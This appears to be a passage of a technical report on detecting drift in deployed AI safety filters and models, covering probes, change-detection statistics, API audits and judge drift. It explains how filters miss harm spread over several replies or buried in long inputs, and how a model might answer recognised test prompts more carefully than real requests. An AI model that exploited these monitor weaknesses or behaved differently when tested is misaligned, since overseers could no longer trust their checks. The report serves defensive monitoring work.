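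Adding one extract caused most of the loss in accuracy, and going up to ten added little. This may still be consistent with the steady decline in *LongGuard*, because ten extracts are short compared with 32,000 words. A guard can apparently lose some accuracy as soon as the format changes and much more once the relevant passage becomes a tiny part of the text.

### What OpenAI said about long conversations

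OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, the model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. In the leak formula, this raises *p*. OpenAI also admitted that some content had escaped blocking, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. This second problem concerns *D*. The company gave no figures for either problem, so outsiders could not estimate their combined effect.

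About a week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and add parental controls. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI then reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the intended response in 91 per cent of suicide-related tests, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI also reported that the model was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, harder conversations.

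OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described further training and safety summaries, a new kind of record. These are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time when they are relevant to a later conversation. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If these are relative gains, an improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, leaving 70 per cent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent unsafe. These results come from the company's own tests, on cases it designed to be difficult.

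### Harm spread over several replies

Safety summaries address the problem that a filter judging one output at a time can miss a violation spread across several. Suppose the refund assistant may give any customer a goodwill credit of £20. A customer with £60 headphones, well past the thirty days, receives one credit on Monday, one on Wednesday and one on Friday. Each reply is within policy, but the three credits together refund the full price.

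Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because each of the three replies could be identical to one that another customer properly received. A filter that blocked them would block all goodwill credits. If the assistant starts splitting refunds this way, the filter will catch a smaller share of the refunds that break the policy, but its score on a test set of single replies will not change. Cutting conversations into chunks can make detection even harder by separating the parts of a refund. The filter needs a record that connects those parts, which for credits could simply be a running total per customer.

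### A new model, filter or policy

An update to the model changes the activations that a probe measures, even when the text stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates.

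In nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. In nine other comparisons, mostly of updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, the rate at least doubled in two and fell sharply in one. The two groups also differed in their data and prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

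The sharp fall came with an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's detection rate dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, which would multiply leaks by about 2.4 even if violations were no more frequent. Yet AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. To see how this can happen, suppose the threshold is 0.80, a harmful prompt scores 0.85 and a harmless one scores 0.60. If an update lowers both scores by 0.10, the harmful prompt still ranks higher, but the filter no longer blocks it.

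Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported a much worse collapse. They added artificial noise to a model's internal values, and a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14 per cent, so a monitor that tracked confidence would have missed most of the damage. But in the 18 comparisons with real model versions, AUROC never moved by more than 0.006. The artificial noise was probably far larger than the rotation of about one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe, because their formula for random noise in 896 dimensions gives about thirty degrees. They also caution that real updates may behave differently.

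A filter that reads only text is less vulnerable to a change of model, since a new model can affect it only by writing differently. It can still become outdated when the policy changes, because it has learned to pass replies that the new policy forbids. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image filters on one of five policy levels and tested them on the others. One filter ended up labelling every image safe and scored zero on all the policies it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning on the same data produced filters that adapted better.

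Switching to a different filter can also change the policy unintentionally, because filters enforce different rules. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that filters' policies were inconsistent with one another and with the public test sets. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that filters with strong results on well-known tests did poorly on the finer categories a particular business needs. As a solution, the paper proposes an adaptable filter developed by its own team at the gaming platform Roblox.

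### Skewed review data

Companies usually learn about their filters from the replies that the filters block. In the retailer's bad month, an employee who reviewed every blocked reply would label 95 violations and about 1,000 false alarms, but would not see the 105 leaks. If the retailer calculated the detection rate from these labels, it would get 100 per cent, because the filter caught every violation in the data.

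Retraining on such data can make the filter worse. The new filter gets many examples of acceptable replies that look suspicious and learns to pass them. It gets no examples of the voucher offers that the old filter missed, unless someone assumes that every reply that passed was fine, in which case some of these offers may enter the training set labelled as acceptable. *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI* (Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a position paper on AI that runs on local devices, makes the general point that a system's own actions affect what it observes and which feedback becomes available, so its data no longer represent the world independently of its decisions.

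The random sample of passed replies also corrects this, as long as the retailer records each reply's chance of selection. If employees review every blocked reply but only one in 100 passed replies, each violation they find among the passed replies should count as 100 in any estimate.

### Guarantees that depend on old data

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn past examples into a guarantee about the next case. Suppose the retailer has 99 known violations, none of which it used to train the filter, and wants to miss no more than 5 per cent of future ones. It scores all 99 and blocks any reply that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest. If the next violation comes from the same source, and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it lands in one of the lowest five. In general, with *n*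 violations and a cut at the *k*-th lowest score,

chance of missing the next violation ≤ *k* / (*n* + 1)

The attraction is that this holds for any classifier, good or bad. A bad one simply blocks more acceptable replies.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 violations is equally probable, so the newest is equally likely to hold any rank by score. Drift breaks this condition. If the assistant starts offering vouchers and the filter gives those offers low scores, new violations will fall in the lowest five places far more than 5 per cent of the time. Even without drift, the guarantee covers only the average across all violations, so a filter could miss every voucher offer and still meet the target if such offers were rare.

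Adaptive versions recover part of the guarantee. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, explains a method that Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, which gives each old example a weight:

weight of *x* = how common *x* is in live use / how common *x* was in the calibration data

If complaints about headphones were 10 per cent of the old violations and are 40 per cent of the new ones, reweighting counts each old headphone case four times as much as before. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and only the mix of cases has changed. Reweighting cannot correct for a policy change, because the same reply then gets a different label. It also cannot help with vouchers if the old data contain no voucher cases.

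Leong tried the method on four safety classifiers, and it failed without warning on three of them. The program that estimated the weights separated old data from new perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, and the weighting had no effect. For one type of shift, first reducing the classifiers' internal values to 32 dimensions increased the share of cases the guarantee covered, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. The test also compared mostly harmful new prompts with harmless old ones, a bigger difference than most deployers would see.

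Gibbs and Candès proposed a different approach in 2021 that does not need exchangeability. It adjusts a working target *a* after every case. For a filter that should miss 5 per cent of violations,

new *a* = old *a* + γ(0.05 − *m*)

where *m* is 1 if the filter missed the last violation and 0 if it caught it, γ is a small step size, and a lower *a* makes the filter stricter. One miss lowers *a* by 0.95γ and each catch raises it by 0.05γ, so the setting balances only when the filter misses one violation in 20. This controls the long-run average under any kind of drift, although a bad month can still occur if better ones make up for it. However, the method has to learn about each miss, and a company that reviews only blocked replies never does. Applied to the retailer's log, the rule would record nothing but catches and keep loosening the filter.

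### When quick retraining is enough

Defenders of output filters reply that a filter does not have to last, because its owner can update it within days. Some evidence supports this. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that predicted which forum questions would attract attention. The AUROC of a version trained once fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks, while a regularly updated version stayed much more stable. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that a toxic-comment model retrained on selected hard cases after a drift alarm caught more toxic content than one left unchanged or one retrained on a random balanced sample.

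Some repairs require no new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1 per cent of them, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. They could also use these prompts to estimate whether that rate had at least doubled or halved. The estimate caught about 92 per cent of such changes across the models' layers, while a check based on AUROC caught about 2 per cent. But measuring *D* requires labelled violations, so this check would miss the problem in the retailer's case, where false positives have not changed.

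Quick retraining is enough when the owner knows something has changed, can obtain examples of the new violations, and can tolerate those that get past the filter in the meantime. A planned change of policy often meets these conditions, since the retailer knows the date and can write new examples before then. Retraining does not help if the filter lacks the information it needs, such as a delivery date or the credits a customer has already received.

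When drift is unplanned, the time it takes to notice usually matters more than the time it takes to repair the filter. At 105 leaks a month, the retailer's filter lets through about 3.5 mistaken refunds a day. If the retailer takes 90 days to notice and two to retrain, about 320 get through, and retraining in one day instead of two would prevent only three or four of them. The retailer can absorb these refunds and perhaps recover some of the money, but a provider whose filter guards against instructions for weapons cannot take back what it has already released.

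## Detecting change from behaviour

To notice sooner that its filter is failing, the retailer can look for changes in the assistant's replies to customers or send the assistant the same test prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers.

### Live traffic and fixed prompts

Live traffic includes conditions that are hard to imitate in a test, such as long conversations, years of stored notes and customers who find unplanned uses for the assistant. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests scoring each completed interaction, for example on safety or agreement with a later human correction, and watching the scores for a lasting shift. Like the count of blocked replies, the scores alone do not show whether the inputs, the system or the policy has changed. They can also be hard to produce, because a program can count refund promises more easily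 than it can judge whether they broke the policy.

Fixed prompts keep changes in customers' requests from affecting the comparison. The retailer could write 200 refund cases with invented order records and run them every night through the same application, with the payment tool disconnected. Since the cases stay the same, a lasting difference in the answers must come from the system. The retailer already knows the right answer to each case, so it needs no new labels.

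But the cases cover only what their writers thought of. A nightly run could easily miss a fault like Claude's misrouted requests, which at first affected less than 1 per cent of the requests to one model. The cases would also not show when customers start asking for something new, which can weaken a filter as much as a new model can.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should come from a period in which the retailer knows of no change, and should be long enough to include ordinary variation such as weekends and sales. It must also be very large to capture events as rare as the refund violations, since even 10,000 labelled replies have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

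Baselines also go out of date. Xie notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or face adaptive inputs. But comparing each month only with the month before can hide slow drift. A violation rate that grew by 5 per cent a month would never look alarming from one month to the next, but would more than triple in two years. The retailer can compare each month with both the previous month and the original baseline, and replace the original only after someone has checked replies from the new period.

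### Measuring the difference

Suppose that a program sorts the assistant's replies to refund requests into three kinds, and that the assistant has begun to offer more vouchers. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new shares are from the baseline. If *p* is the baseline share of each kind of reply and *q* is its share after the change, then

*D* = sum over all kinds of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

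| Kind of reply | Baseline share *p* | New share *q* | ln(*q* / *p*) | *q* × ln(*q* / *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund | 70% | 60% | −0.154 | −0.0925 |
| Promises a refund | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a voucher | 5% | 15% | 1.099 | 0.1648 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.0723 |

The result, 0.0723, is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. After the change, each reply gives this much evidence, on average, for the new shares over the old ones. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of shares are identical. It depends on the order of *p* and *q*, and swapping them here gives 0.053.

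The choice of categories limits what the divergence can measure. If the assistant still promised refunds to 25 per cent of customers but now chose the wrong ones, every share in the table would stay the same and the divergence would be zero.

### Adding up the evidence

A single voucher offer proves little, because 5 per cent of replies contained one before the change. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive replies. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its update rule, which for reply number *n* is

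*W*(*n*) = *W*(*n* − 1) + ln(*q* / *p*), or 0 if that is negative

The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen level *b*. In the example, a voucher offer adds 1.10, a refusal subtracts 0.15 and a promised refund changes nothing. A voucher, a refusal and another voucher would take the sum from 0 to 1.10, then 0.95, then 2.04. Before the change, the evidence averages −0.053 per reply, so the sum keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it averages +0.072, so the sum climbs. The test resets negative totals to zero because a long quiet period would otherwise build up a deficit that a later change would have to overcome.

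A lower alarm level detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues illustrate this with random measurements whose average rises after the 500th by a tenth of their standard deviation, which is too little to notice on a graph. With an alarm level of 2, the test detected the change after 60 more measurements. A level of 1 would have been faster, but it would have produced a false alarm at measurement 112.

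The Shewhart chart, an older method, uses only the latest measurement or batch. It works well for a sudden large change, but it does not accumulate small pieces of evidence as CUSUM does. However, CUSUM's rule uses *q*, so the retailer must specify in advance which change to detect.

### Why repeated looks need sequential methods

An ordinary statistical test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in one planned comparison. If the retailer ran 20 independent comparisons on an unchanged assistant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent.

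Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common way of detecting change in streams of scores from a judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. The method repeats an ordinary statistical test on a moving window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

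Sequential methods account for repeated checks. In CUSUM, the alarm level controls the average number of scores between false alarms. Li uses a different method, which works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each new score, bets that quality has fallen. If it has not fallen, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. Setting the alarm at £20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent, however often anyone checks.

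### How long a doubling takes to notice

The average delay of a CUSUM test is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run between false alarms) / *D*

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation supplies *D* nats on average, and limiting false alarms to one in γ observations means waiting for ln γ nats before raising an alarm. If the retailer accepts one false alarm per million replies, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. After the shift towards vouchers, that much evidence would accumulate in about 190 replies to refund requests.

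Violations are much rarer than vouchers. Suppose that the violation rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and that people label each reviewed reply without error. Then

*D* = 0.0002 × ln(0.0002 / 0.0001) + 0.9998 × ln(0.9998 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.0000386

delay ≈ 13.8 / 0.0000386 ≈ 358,000 reviewed replies

If employees review 1 per cent of replies, 358,000 reviews correspond to about 36 million replies, or three years of the assistant's traffic. In that time, about 3,600 more replies would break the policy than at the old rate. A stricter limit on false alarms adds comparatively little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of reviews per false alarm. Allowing one false alarm per ten million reviews instead of one per million lengthens the delay by only a sixth.

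The approximation is too pessimistic for events this rare. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the run between false alarms grows in proportion to *e*^*b*, and the formula ignores the constant of proportionality, which is very large in this example. An alarm level of 13.8 would produce a false alarm only about once in 40 billion reviews, far less often than the retailer asked for. An exact calculation for one false alarm per million reviews gives a level of about 3.3, which roughly five violations close together would reach. At that level, the average delay is about 68,000 reviews, or nearly seven months, compared with three years at the standard cautious setting.

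Both figures assume perfect labels. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable reply in 1,000 as a violation, the apparent rate would rise from about 11 to 12 in 10,000 replies instead of from 1 to 2. Detection would then take about nine times as long, by the approximation.

An uncertain baseline also makes detection slower. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, show that the delay then depends on the smallest divergence between the changed behaviour and any baseline that counts as normal. If the retailer knew only that its normal rate was at most 1.5 in 10,000, it would take about five times as long to detect a rise to 2 in 10,000 as it would if it knew the normal rate was 1 in 10,000.

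### Looking where violations are likely

Targeted sampling also shortens the delay. If all the violations again occur among the 10,000 replies a month about orders delivered more than thirty days ago, a doubling of violations raises the rate in this group from 1 to 2 in 100. Reviewing the whole group takes as much work as reviewing a random 1 per cent of all replies.

| Replies reviewed | Divergence per reply | Delay by the approximation | Delay by exact calculation |
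|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% | 0.0000386 | 358,000 reviews, or three years | About 68,000 reviews, or seven months |
| All those about late orders | 0.0039 | 3,500 reviews, or 11 days | About 1,800 reviews, or less than a week |

The gain depends on whether the retailer has guessed correctly where violations occur. If the assistant started refunding orders that were never placed, a reviewer who read only replies about late orders would miss the change, so some random sampling is still worthwhile.

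Li's experiments support monitoring groups separately. An inexpensive judge scored every item and a stronger judge scored a sample, while quality fell slightly in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, whether the stronger judge scored 10, 20 or 30 per cent of items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates, though not in every run. Li created the drift artificially, so the result shows that pooling can hide a local change but not how often such changes occur.

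Monitoring more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so each group's test has to be stricter. With ten groups, each test would need to run about ten times as long between false alarms, which by the approximation adds about a sixth to the detection delay. That increase is small compared with the effect of a hundredfold rise in divergence.

The filter's flag count did not change in the retailer's bad month, so no alarm level would help a detector that received only those flags. When *p* equals *q*, every reply contributes zero evidence, the divergence is zero, and the formula gives an infinite delay.

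### Early tests of models behind an interface

A deployer that rents a model can also test it directly, outside its own application. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent between versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

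The average answer from the June version of GPT-4 had shrunk from 638 characters to four. This version usually skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for, and it called nearly every number composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so it got about half of the answers right. If all the numbers had been composite, it would have scored nearly 100 per cent and the change would have looked like an improvement. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that behaviour changed, but it is a poor measure of how much mathematical ability the model lost.

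These versions were openly labelled, so the comparison did not uncover a hidden update. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5 per cent. But frequent benchmarking soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

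*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares replies from a service with replies from a reference, without marking them right or wrong. The reference can be a trusted copy of an open model or the same service at an earlier date. The test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If replies from one source match each other more than they match replies from the other, the two sources probably behave differently. Shuffling the replies between the sources shows how large a gap could arise by chance.

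With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent across changes that included quantization and hidden watermarks. Power was much lower for a model stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, a change that may matter little to users. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular host. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1, but hourly audits would soon become expensive.

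### Token probabilities and borderline prompts

More recent methods cost less because they request only one token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the server is handling other requests. The test therefore averages each token's value over several replies and measures the average difference between two periods.

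The method works with such a short prompt because fine-tuning, quantization and similar changes usually affect all of a model's weights, and so affect its reply to almost any prompt. It can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. But it needs token probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, disclosed.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by looking for borderline prompts, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With greedy decoding, a model usually gives the same answer every time, and a small change to its weights does not change that answer. But when the prompt is borderline, the answer varies between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

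The software finds borderline prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each borderline prompt 50 times as a baseline. Later tests send five of these prompts three times each. They use several prompts because a prompt evenly split between two answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance that all five do this is about one in 1,000.

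The table compares the methods on deliberately small changes to open models. AUROC measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly testing at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The figures for borderline prompts come from a later experiment with more models, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | AUROC | Cost per year | Found in commercial services |
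|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | No | 0.878 | $332 | Not used |
| Model Equality Testing | No | 0.670 | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the released weights |
| Token probabilities | Yes | 0.915 | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Borderline prompts | No | 0.9 | $2.20 | 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

An hourly alarm based on a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 needs further precautions against false positives. Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year. In the study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. For borderline prompts, they required the new behaviour to last at least four days.

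Few of the changes were confirmed. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. One of the eight changes found with borderline prompts matched a public record that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Both sets of results probably include real changes that nobody announced, but neither gives a reliable rate for the industry. The borderline-prompt study, for example, monitored only inexpensive endpoints.

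Tracking token probabilities revealed no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints. This does not contradict the many backend labels that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded, because the tracking used a strict alarm rule that would miss many small shifts.

For the retailer, an inexpensive hourly test could decide when to run the 200 refund cases and the filter's stored violations. It would not replace them, because the reply to a single letter doesn't show how the system handles refunds. It also shows little about how an agent behaves over a long task, which researchers have studied less. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, which was validity over time in only 14.

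### Harmless changes and missed ones

A sensitive test will also detect changes that don't matter. Tracking token probabilities at the host Chutes raised an alarm when the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The cause was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since it can affect the reproducibility of research. A retailer with one engineer on duty may care more about whether the alarm justifies an afternoon of investigation.

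The size of a statistical difference between outputs is only a limited guide to the difference in accuracy. Gao and colleagues found a moderate correlation between their measure of distance and differences in accuracy on programming problems, with distance explaining about 39 per cent of the variation in those differences. Some services had similar accuracy despite a large distance between them because they gave different wrong answers.

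A passed test is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On two benchmarks, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were statistically distinguishable from the official ones. The researchers warn against treating a pass as proof that the models match, because the test compares only the replies it sampled. A test of the first token would likewise miss a provider that only made its model stop writing sooner.

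### When another model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so companies increasingly use a language model as the judge. The resulting gain in detection speed can be modest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from a model to monitor a question-answering system. The researchers made the questions harder from step 200, and the error rate passed its permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone, cutting the delay after step 280 by about an eighth.

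A judge can also drift, since it often runs behind an interface that its provider can update. If the judge becomes stricter, the retailer's assistant will appear to get worse even though its replies have not changed. If the judge becomes more lenient while the assistant gets worse, the two changes can cancel out.

Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When the main monitor raises an alarm, the software waits for a set number of further items. If the anchor set has also triggered an alarm by then, the software attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

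Li tested this with two real changes to the judge. In the first, a different version of Google's Gemini took over as judge, and the method identified judge drift in all 60 runs. In the second, the judge received a stricter scoring prompt, which also set off the main monitor. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. The errors occur when the main monitor responds faster than the anchor scores, so the judge has to score anchors often enough to prevent this.

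The rule misses a change in the product if the judge changes at about the same time. By design, it attributes the change to the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer a sound basis for assessing the product. Someone would have to repair the judge and rescore the recent replies. The anchors also cover only the kinds of violation that people knew about when they labelled the anchors, as with the filter's stored violations.

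### Systems that recognise a test

Fixed prompts measure ordinary behaviour only if the system treats them like ordinary requests, and a single-letter prompt sent every hour is easy to spot. In their study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could send such requests to an unchanged copy of the model, or store the old probabilities and return those. They expect that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

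A provider can also make the tests more expensive without faking anything. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own interface. The requirement may have been unrelated to monitoring, but it ended one-token tests through OpenRouter.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test to audit providers that might reroute suspicious requests. The test avoids recognisable query patterns and compares the service's behaviour with that of an authentic copy of the model. The auditor has to run this copy locally, so the test does not work for closed models.

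Language models can also respond differently to prompts that look like tests, without anyone at the provider arranging it. A constant difference would do little to hide a change, because it would affect the baseline and later runs equally, but a growing difference could hide one. If a new model recognised more of the retailer's 200 cases as tests, it could answer them more carefully than the old model did while promising more refunds to real customers.

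The retailer can make its test cases harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, varying names and dates, and sending them at different hours among ordinary requests. Each variation makes successive runs slightly less comparable, so the retailer needs more cases to detect a change of the same size. If the retailer instead reviews live replies, selected at random after the assistant has written them, nothing in a customer's request can reveal that someone will check the answer.

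## Reading signals inside the model

The tests described so far detect a change only after it has altered what the assistant writes. A provider can also examine the model while it is working, either by reading its internal numerical state with an activation probe or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Either signal might show, before the customer receives the reply, that the refund assistant is about to make an exception.

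### Making and running a probe

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, reflect both the token and the text before it. Suppose the retailer runs an open model on its own servers and wants a probe that detects refund promises that break its policy. The retailer collects past replies that people have labelled as violations or as acceptable. It runs each reply through the model again, with the conversation that led to it, and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle.

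Training then finds a weight for each activation so that violations get high scores and acceptable replies get low ones. In the simplest kind, a linear probe,

score = average over all tokens of (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) + *b*

where the *x*s are a token's activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Take a model with only two activations per token, and a probe with weights of 2 and −1 and a *b* of zero. A token with activations of 3 and 1 scores 5, a token with activations of 0 and 2 scores −2, and a text made of these two tokens scores 1.5. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations point along it.

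The last step is to set a threshold. Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose thresholds that minimised a weighted count of errors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a wrong flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, and 25 times as much as a wrong flag on a harmless security question that resembled an attack. In live use, the software computes the score as the model reads the text. When the score exceeds the threshold, it can block the request or pass it to a slower check.

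Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. A separate language model used as a classifier would have to read the whole text again, which could double the serving cost. Google DeepMind estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as such a classifier. The probe it selected had a weighted error rate of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71 per cent for the smaller Flash Lite. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

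A retailer that rents a closed model cannot access the activations, so it would have to ask the provider to train and run the probe, and give the provider labelled examples of the violations it wants to detect.

### Long inputs

Google DeepMind trained most of its probes on short texts, then tested them on requests surrounded by whole repositories of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how several designs performed.

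| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets in the average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
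| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose a request contains five harmful tokens that score 6 and 15 harmless ones that score −1. The average is 0.75, and a threshold of zero would flag it. Adding 980 more harmless tokens at −1 each lowers the average to −0.965, so the request passes. Text-reading guards had the same problem with harmful passages inside Wikipedia articles.

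Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but in a text of a million tokens, some harmless ones are likely to score high by accident. One variant of this design wrongly flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless inputs. Averaging over short windows is a compromise that limits how much one odd token can raise the score while keeping distant text from lowering it.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. The window design was almost as accurate with only short training texts, but it helped only with length. The same probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though it had been trained on such conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent. The study covered one subject and only the users' inputs, so it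 does not show how well a probe would detect a bad promise in a reply. Google has since used the findings to put probes into live versions of Gemini.

### Rechecking a probe after an update

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model, which is why some of Shire and Kim's probes went wrong after the model was updated. In the two-activation example, a token that used to produce 3 and 1 might now produce 2 and 2, which would lower its score from 5 to 2.

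To recheck the probe, its owner only has to run each stored example through the new model once, so computing power costs little compared with the labels. With 300 labelled violations, an estimated detection rate of 95 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. At 100 violations a month, the retailer would need three months to gather that many, even if it found every one. Long conversations, other languages and new kinds of offer each need their own examples. Google DeepMind used nine separate test sets for cyberattacks alone.

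After the model is replaced, customer messages that were already labelled are still valid tests for a probe that reads those messages, provided the policy has not changed. If the probe reads replies, someone has to label a fresh sample, because the new model may word its promises differently.

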